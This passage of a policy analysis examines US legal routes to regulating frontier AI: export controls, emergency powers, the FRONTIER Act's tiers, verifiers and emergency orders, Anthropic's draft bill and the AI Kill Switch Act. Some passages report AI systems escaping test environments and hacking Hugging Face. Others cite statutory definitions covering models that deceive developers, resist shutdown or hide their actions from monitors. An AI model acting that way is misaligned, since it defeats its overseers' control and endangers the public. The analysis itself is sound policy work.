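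Courts can still consider claims that an official violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers in a statute. Claims that an official exceeded a statute rarely succeed when the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply, and the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass in a 2025 case about nuclear waste. The exemption may also make *Loper Bright* less useful to a developer, because the Court based that decision on the same act.

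Anthropic's best constitutional argument would probably have been that the export order was retaliation for its dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and presented it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. But the government could answer that two weeks later it asked OpenAI to restrict a similar model, which suggests that officials were worried about what the models could do and not only about Anthropic.

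Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the 2018 Act and the emergency economic powers law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, which let the government argue that the judge had nothing left to decide. Commerce could do the same in a future case, so a developer might lose weeks of sales without learning whether the order was legal.

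### Emergency economic powers

A president could also try to invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law that Trump used for his tariffs. The president would first have to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States, and could then investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

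The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) did not take away the president's power to block exports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is the power a president would most need against an AI model. The Act expressly lets a president "prevent or prohibit" exports, and presidents used it to keep the export regulations in force between 2001 and 2018, after an earlier export statute had lapsed. Blocking foreign customers from a model would therefore be a much more natural use of the Act than imposing a tariff.

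The ruling would make it harder for a president to turn that power into a general system of AI regulation. The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. Their view is not binding precedent, but a developer would certainly cite it, and all six justices in the majority read the Act's list of powers closely. The listed power to "direct and compel" applies only to dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, though its wording might seem to cover a safety audit.

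One advantage of the Act over the export regulations is that remote access is less of an obstacle, since the Treasury Department has already used the Act to stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. Harvard Law Review still considers it the shakier basis, because Congress has barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's written answers.

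Biden's AI order used the same emergency law more modestly. It directed Commerce to make American cloud companies report foreign customers that trained large models with potential for malicious hacking, and Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024. This purpose fits the Act well, because both the customer and the threat are foreign. Misuse of Firm C's model by a foreign intelligence service could also qualify as a foreign threat, but carelessness in C's own laboratory would not. If all of C's customers and investors were American, the president would have almost nothing to regulate under the Act.

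## Whom a federal statute would cover and what it would require

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would put safety duties on frontier developers whether or not they deal with the government. Two more members of each party cosponsored it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925 and records no action since its referral that day to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

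The bill is the shorter successor to the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released for comment on June 4. That draft was 269 pages long and also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the new bill as legislative text for one part of the draft.

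The draft would have required every large developer to hire an outside verifier licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. The bill requires this only of the very largest developers and assigns the licensing to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It also omits the draft's protection for whistleblowers. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft applied a revenue test even to ordinary frontier developers. The bill drops that test, so its basic duties would reach companies that the draft would not have covered.

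### How a definition binds a company

A statute binds every company that meets its definitions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope "may seem small" but have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The wording follows the Constitution, which lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Almost any company that sells AI or uses it in its business meets the commerce requirement. The imaginary Firms A, B and C, which have different ties to the government, would all qualify once they began a large enough training run.

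The bill uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The model must also be trained on a broad data set, produce general output and be adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on DNA would probably not qualify, whatever its size. Biden's order set a separate, lower threshold for such models, so the bill is narrower than the order on one of the dangers that most worried the order's drafters.

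The bill then sorts frontier developers by size. Each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
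| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization |

A developer recalculates its tier on the first day of each month, including its affiliates' figures. All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI, so a company with a large advertising or retail business would meet both revenue tests before selling any AI products. The tests therefore matter mainly for companies that work only on AI. The definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it leaves out a parent that owns a developer directly. This is presumably a drafting error, but a developer's lawyers could exploit it.

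### What each tier must do

Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it releases the model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, and any assessment of catastrophic risk and its results. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

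However, the report needs to include only the risk assessments that the developer carried out under its safety framework, and developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework, so a small developer could publish a complete report on a model it had never tested for danger. The reporting duty under Biden had a similar gap.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. These include theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

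Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, supported it by pointing to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," she said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). An escape like that would probably count as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the phrase. But the developer would report it confidentially, and the Under Secretary would send Congress only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents once a year, starting by January 2028.

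Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish safety frameworks, the duty that most resembles their existing voluntary policies. Each framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, brings in outside assessors, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

By requiring a company to "comply with" its own framework, the bill would make the framework a legal duty, though the company could still change it. After a material change, it would have 30 days to publish its reasons. Under this bill, Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its promise to pause development, as long as it explained why and its new framework met the government's minimum requirements. The bill would prevent a company from quietly ignoring its framework, which is an improvement on the voluntary agreements,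 but it wouldn't by itself keep the framework strict.

Large developers must also register and pay a fee. They cannot develop, release or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file that names their main owners and contacts. The bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting a complete and accurate statement, so the registration requirement is not a licensing system.

### Following a plan and having a good one

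Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor needs experience with frontier model safety and access to the company's records, staff and systems. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor may recommend better ways to ensure compliance, but doesn't have to decide whether the framework would prevent a disaster.

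Very large developers must have someone answer that harder question. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the two jobs to grading an essay. A professor can quickly see that a student has written a complete answer on the right subject, but judging whether the argument is sound takes much more work.

Suppose Firm C promises in its framework to ask its model 50 questions about dangerous pathogens before each release. An auditor can confirm that C asked the questions and recorded the answers. A verifier would assess whether 50 questions could reveal a dangerous ability, whether C gave the model the tools a terrorist might have, and what C would do after a bad result. If C is large but not very large, nobody has to assess those things. The White House accord has the same weakness. The bill partly addresses it by requiring the Under Secretary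 to set minimum requirements for every framework.

An independent verification organization (IVO) must apply to the Under Secretary for a license. The application describes its tests and methods, how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem, how it would keep up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its whole plan is adequate. An IVO loses its license if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

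Once hired, the IVO can see the developer's unredacted records and speak to its staff. It reports at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time so that the developer can't edit unfavorable findings first. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days. The developer publishes each regular report, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

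The standard the IVO applies is less precise than this timetable. The IVO judges whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Some balancing is unavoidable, because a rule that allowed no risk would ban every frontier model. But a developer that expects its model to help cure cancer could justify a great deal of danger, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Under Secretary can narrow the range of conclusions by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

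The bill also never plainly requires a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. The developer must hire the IVO, give it access, respond on time and tell the truth. If the IVO concludes that Firm C's safeguards are inadequate, and C replies that it disagrees and will change nothing, C has arguably met its duties. The Under Secretary and the public would know about the dispute, which would put pressure on C. The government could also step in if the danger were imminent, but for a serious danger that isn't imminent, the bill relies on that pressure. The Under Secretary might try to require corrections by regulation, because the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase appears in a list about the licensing of IVOs, so a developer could argue that it applies only to them.

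Supporters expect competition to make the system work. Fathom, which supports independent verification, praises the bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. King expects developers to avoid an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent.

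Developers choose their own IVO, and one that wants to release a model next month has a reason to avoid an IVO with a reputation for being strict. The threat of losing a license should discourage the worst leniency, but catastrophes are rare, so years might pass before anyone discovers that an IVO's methods are poor. The bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophes unless it engaged in willful misconduct. It would be safer to let the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers, or at least to make developers change them every few years.

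### Five cases at the edges

A company could spend $12 billion in three years and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but have no revenue because it is still doing research. It would pass the spending test for a very large developer but fail the revenue test for even a large one. It would have to report incidents and publish a report if it released the model. It would not need a safety framework, an audit, an IVO or a place on the register.

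King calls this a loophole and proposes classifying a developer as "very large" if it passes either test. Another sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, said the thresholds are meant to spare startups unnecessary red tape. That is a good reason to exempt a company with little money, but one that can spend $12 billion on AI can afford an auditor. King's change goes slightly too far, since a retailer with $5 billion in revenue and one modest frontier model would then need an IVO. Dropping the revenue tests and keeping the spending tests would be simpler.

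If a profitable developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and has never trained anything larger, it is not a frontier developer and the bill imposes no requirements on it. It can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages, because another 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26. More efficient training, however, could keep it below the threshold. If better methods let it match a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations using a third of the computing, it would need only about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. Even a very large developer could release a model like that without publishing a report, since the duty to publish applies only to frontier models.

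The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The bill nonetheless requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it captures the models that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Greater algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, because it lets a developer build the same dangerous model with fewer operations. The Under Secretary would have to consider this evidence but could not lower the threshold in response.

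Letting an agency raise the computing threshold but not lower it would stop the agency from gradually extending its own power to thousands of smaller companies, and Congress could still lower the threshold itself. But given its record on AI so far, Congress probably would not do so quickly. King would let the Under Secretary move the threshold in either direction. He would also have the Commerce Department choose tests of potentially catastrophic abilities, and the law would cover any model that scored high enough on them. Covering models by test score fits the danger better than any computing threshold, though a company would have to test a model before it knew whether the law applied. Congress could solve that problem by requiring the tests only above a much lower computing threshold.

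The bill would cover a foreign developer that took part in American commerce, with no exemption for foreign firms. A Paris company that trained a frontier model and sold access to customers in Chicago would owe the same reports as an American company of its size. Its position would be less clear if it only posted the weights online and had no American customers, staff or bank account. Courts generally presume that a federal statute does not govern conduct abroad unless Congress clearly says so, and a reference to "foreign commerce" has not usually been enough. The company could argue that the law does not cover its training and internal safety practices, even if Americans download the model. It would also have little to lose by ignoring a penalty.

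The bill treats an open-weight release as a deployment because the developer makes the model available for others to use, copy and modify. A company that has sold access to a model for months and then publishes its weights would have to issue a new report if the change required a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill is broader here than the White House testing framework, which reportedly leaves out open-weight models for now. But the developer can publish the report and the weights at the same time, without waiting for its IVO's next report. That report may come months later, when the weights can no longer be recalled.

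Open weights also make it unclear who counts as the developer. A university might download a frontier model and fine-tune it for a few thousand dollars. The bill seems to count the computing used in the original training run toward the modified model's total, which could make the university a frontier developer that must file reports. A court would more likely count only the computing the university itself used, since the sponsors say they are aiming at a handful of companies. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill that says which computing counts.

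Finally, suppose Firm C trains a powerful model and uses it only internally, to write code and design its next model. This is still a frontier model, because the bill's definition covers models "used" in commerce as well as those sold. C doesn't have to publish a model report, because it hasn't given the model to anyone outside the company. If C is large, though, it must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and it must send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule. If C is very large, its IVO must also assess those risks.

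This is one of the bill's main advantages over safety conditions in federal contracts. The protection is weakest for the rich research company in the first case. If it kept its model in-house, it would have no obligations to the government until something went wrong.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft relies on outside evaluators who periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay the evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on their findings. If they find an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they must tell the Commerce Department within 72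 hours of finishing the assessment.

The list is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The larger difference is that evaluators would register with Commerce but need no license, and they could certify their own qualifications (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim cites Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who warns that auditors would end up competing to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

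Bullock's objection is convincing. The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer choose its verifier, but a verifier that does careless work can lose its license. Under Anthropic's draft, a careless evaluator would risk only its reputation, and developers might prefer to hire one. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made licensing central to the 2023 proposal for private regulators, but the draft kept the private evaluators without the licenses. The draft also fell short of Anthropic's own policy paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which said that governments and industry should develop independent evaluators by "setting standards for them".

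Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's experience with what he calls a capricious executive branch. The company has reason to fear official discretion after the export order and its blacklisting by the Pentagon. A hostile Commerce Department could license only evaluators that shared its hostility. But Congress could guard against that with published criteria and a right to appeal, and still keep unqualified evaluators out.

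Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways of handling containment failures and the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the draft after AI safety advocates objected to it. That promise mainly concerned the wording on state law, though Anthropic's head of federal affairs suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

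The next month, Anthropic's chief executive published a more ambitious plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It outlines legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the proposals as rules for all frontier AI companies and says that they were not well received outside Anthropic.

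The first two principles overlap with the FRONTIER Act. The third goes further, because an embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's. An IVO gets access "upon request", so it has to know what to ask for. Evaluators who attend meetings and see experiments as they happen would be more likely to notice a problem that the company has not recognized or does not want to mention. They might also grow too friendly with the people they evaluate, so Congress should limit how long each one stays.

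The FRONTIER Act has nothing like the last two principles. Its duties govern how carefully a company works but don't limit how fast. Amodei suggests making a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could start using the stronger model at once and describe the risks in its next quarterly summary, which might reach Commerce after the model had done much of the work. A waiting period for every developer would also remove the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone. But Amodei has written only an outline, and Congress would have to define "much stronger" precisely enough for a company to know when the waiting period had begun.

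### Duties in the statute and duties in agency rules

Congress would have to decide how much to specify in the statute and how much to leave to an agency. A duty in the statute applies even if the responsible agency is slow or hostile, but only Congress can correct it. An agency can update its own rules more easily, but it can also write weak ones.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would decide who is covered, what subjects a framework must address, when reports are due and what an IVO must examine. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations, after public notice and comment. One would set minimum requirements for frameworks, another would govern the licensing of IVOs, and the third would explain which changes to a model or framework are significant enough to require new disclosures. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this rulemaking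 authority "narrow". The Under Secretary would also have to review the rules on frameworks at least once a year.

King thinks that leaving technical standards out of the statute is among the bill's best features, because today's tests will become outdated. He is right about the tests. If Congress had listed particular biological questions in 2023, developers might still be asking them. Leaving the standards to the Under Secretary is also much safer in court than stretching an old statute, because a judge who interprets the law independently, as *Loper Bright* requires, would find that Congress had expressly told the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

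The bill does less to ensure that someone can do this work. It creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions, sets up no staff, and authorizes no money for the job beyond fees that cover the cost of registration. This is the main complaint in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. By contrast, King notes, the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029. In June, the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI could supply the testing methods, as King recommends, but the Under Secretary would still need people to write rules, read incident reports and judge applications from IVOs.

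The deadline is also optimistic. Mark and Scher estimate that White House review and public comment can take about 210 days, not counting the time spent writing the rule. The bill does not exempt the Under Secretary from review or comment.

A delay would affect some duties much more than others. The duty to publish model reports has no separate starting date, so it would apply once the bill became law. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits within a year, even if the Under Secretary had not finished the minimum requirements. But very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If the rules took the full 180 days and the first license followed immediately, these developers would still have about 18 months before they needed an IVO.

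If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, that duty would never begin. An administration that disliked the law could suspend its most demanding part without repealing anything, by leaving applications unanswered. Congress could prevent this by setting a date for the first assessments and letting developers use a qualified auditor until IVOs were licensed.

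## Enforcement and the power to stop a model

If Firm C ignored its duties under the FRONTIER Act, someone would have to notice, prove the violation in court and collect a penalty large enough to matter to the firm. The bill provides better for the lawsuit than for detecting violations.

### Who would investigate and who would sue

The Under Secretary would receive C's incident reports but could not subpoena its documents or make its employees testify. A report needs to include little beyond the date of the event, why it counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use, though the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, contrasts this with aviation, where one office collects confidential reports of near misses and the National Transportation Safety Board, which has subpoena power, investigates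 crashes.

The gap matters less for very large developers. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), which already has access to the company's records and staff. Smaller developers have no IVO, so the Under Secretary could do little more than ask them questions.

The U.S. attorney general could sue any developer that broke the rules, asking for a fine and a court order to comply. State attorneys general who opt into the system would receive developers' reports and could bring the same kind of suit. State suits would matter most when an administration doesn't want to enforce the law, because the U.S. attorney general works for the president.

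But a hostile administration could obstruct state enforcement. The U.S. House text lets states opt in "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. Congress could prevent this by letting states opt in with a letter. The Justice Department could also halt a state's case by filing its own over the same violations, then settle for very little. The bill gives the public no right to sue developers.

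### What a violation would cost

Most violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. Operating without the required registration costs a large developer $10,000 a day.

A developer that publishes its safety framework 30 days late could owe at most $30 million, at $1 million a day. For Anthropic, that would be about 0.2% of a year's revenue at its February 2026 rate of $14 billion a year. For a developer that barely qualified as very large, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, it would be about 1.8% of average annual revenue. A developer that barely qualified as large, with $50 million over three years, would owe nearly twice its average annual revenue, but it must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so it could probably pay.

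A fixed maximum fine deters the richest developers least, and their models are likely to be the most capable. A company earning $38 million a day might simply pay the fine to release a model on time. Congress could set the maximum as a share of revenue. Until then, a court order is the stronger remedy, because a judge can keep raising the fines on a company that disobeys.

Defying an emergency order to stop a model would cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day. Thirty days could cost $300 million, or about 2% of annual revenue for a company earning $14 billion. A willful violation would also be a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. These criminal penalties would also apply to anyone who willfully directs or induces the violation, so an executive could not treat defiance as just a business expense.

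### Protection for employees who report violations

An employee may be the only person outside C's management who knows that C skipped a test. Any member of the public, including C's staff, can report incidents through the bill's confidential channel. But the Under Secretary is required to review reports only if they come from developers, and the bill does not stop C from firing the employee.

The June discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it the draft's best-designed provision because it covered the whole industry, did not let employees sign away their rights, and had no expiration date. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would provide similar protection in a separate law. Anthropic's draft bill leaves whistleblower protection to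 the states, according to the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Leaving whistleblower protection out of the FRONTIER Act is hard to defend. The protection would put very little burden on an honest developer, and an Under Secretary without subpoena power would depend heavily on insiders for information. Employees whose managers dismiss a safety warning, as OpenAI executives reportedly did, need to be able to report it elsewhere without losing their jobs.

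### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even one still in training or used only internally. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement. An IVO that finds such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that only about five companies would have an IVO, and notes that nobody would have a similar duty to report such a risk at the others.

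"Imminent" is less strict in the bill than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, this definition covers a present risk of a disaster that could be years away. A court might require the disaster to be close, since otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing. Congress should specify whether the disaster itself must be close or only the risk of it.

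The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a hearing of its objections and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip these steps if the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts no more than 45 days.

Suppose Firm C receives a provisional order on March 1. It has until March 11 to request a formal hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer but must show the firm all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on April 10 and the order expires on April 15.

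To keep the model offline, the Secretary would have to issue a final order by then, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. If Commerce has published methods for assessing the danger, the finding must include an assessment that uses them. A final order issued on April 15 would run for 90 days, until July 14. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

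Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once C meets them or the risk has passed. C can also apply to have the order lifted and is entitled to an answer within 14 days. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not promise Anthropic any comparable process.

C's access to the courts is much worse. Until the Secretary issued a final order, C could challenge the provisional one in court only by claiming that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. After the final order, C could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days and could overturn an order that was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

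In this example, C's model would be offline for 45 days before a judge could review whether the Secretary had the facts right. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a judge might never review those facts. The bill does stop the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

Congress would learn of each order sooner, because the Secretary would have to send four committees a copy within three days. The Secretary would also have to tell them within a week of an order ending and report on the use of the power twice a year.

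An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to an unrelated person who had already downloaded the model's weights.

### The clause that makes this the only route

The emergency power would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use another law for this purpose unless that law expressly mentioned the emergency-power section. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

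The clause probably would not have barred the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, at least as Lutnick wrote the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of export control law. The order did restrict a developer's models, but Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence services might use them, not that a disaster on the scale defined in the bill was imminent.

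Anthropic could have argued that this was not the real reason. The clause applies even if catastrophic risk is only a substantial part of the government's motive, and Trump's adviser David Sacks had linked the flaw in Fable 5 to cyber weapons. Courts sometimes look behind an official explanation. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer sue over an export order in a way that export control law does not.

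But to win, Anthropic would have had to show that officials feared a disaster on the bill's scale, while it was telling the public the flaw was minor. The two sides would also switch readings of "imminent" depending on the dispute. A developer fighting an emergency order would want the word to mean very little time, but a developer invoking the exclusivity clause would want it to cover almost any danger.

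As drafted, the clause gives officials a reason to describe a danger as smaller, or more foreign, than they believe it is. Commerce would need evidence and a hearing to keep a model offline because it might kill thousands of people, but perhaps only a letter to cut off foreign users because the model might help spies. Congress could fix this by applying the clause to any order that effectively takes a model away from American users because of what it can do. Export controls would still cover model weights and particular foreign customers.

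*Congress moves at tech pace* also faults the bill for not saying how Commerce would work with the FBI, the Pentagon or the government's cybersecurity agency in a crisis. Officials should not have to decide during an attack whether the FBI can shut down copies of a model that has escaped onto stolen servers. It probably still could, because the clause protects only a developer's own development, deployment and internal use.

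### Anthropic's proposal to make Commerce go to court

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the danger would have to be imminent. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same as those in the FRONTIER Act.

Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft never tells the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A sensible judge would consider that harm anyway, but the developer's lawyers could argue that it counts for less because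 the law lists only the harms of blocking the model.

The draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc. Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that blocking a dangerous model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law.

Cimino defended the approach by comparing it to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but accepted that the burden on Commerce must not be so heavy that it never uses the power. He also said the draft would not replace export controls. If he is right, Commerce could still repeat what it did in June without asking a judge, so the draft might not protect Anthropic from the treatment it has most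 reason to fear.

The company has apparently taken the same position on other proposals. When three senators were drafting a bipartisan bill, Anthropic objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to…*

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a separate bill from the FRONTIER Act, which appeared the same day. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports H.R. 9917, told Computer Weekly that no law guarantees that developers "can actually shut a system down" when it malfunctions.

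A shutdown order is useless if the company can't carry it out, so U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make companies maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut the whole system down. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement. The duty under the *AI Kill Switch Act* would apply to companies that offer outsiders a system whose computing would cost more than $100 million and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, so a developer that used its model only internally would be exempt.

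The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident". The term includes unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes some behavior whether or not it causes harm, such as a model resisting a shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitoring system.

This threshold is lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but it is met only after an incident. If a test showed that C's unreleased model could design a pathogen, Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident, while Commerce could act immediately under the FRONTIER Act. If C's released model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down without hurting anyone, Homeland Security could act, while Commerce would first have to find a risk of catastrophe. Congress could reasonably want both powers.

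The response must be proportionate to the incident, and the bill suggests milder steps than a full shutdown, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department has five days to reply. The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days, without waiting for a final order. But the order has no expiration date, unlike one under the FRONTIER Act.

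Homeland Security would also have the investigative powers that the FRONTIER Act leaves out, including subpoenas and on-site inspections. It could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

### Speed and political misuse

Supporters of a strong emergency power worry that a court would take too long. If C's model can break into hospital networks, attackers can keep using it until it is taken offline. A judge who owes no deference to experts might need days of testimony to decide whether the danger is real. Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the government needs "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

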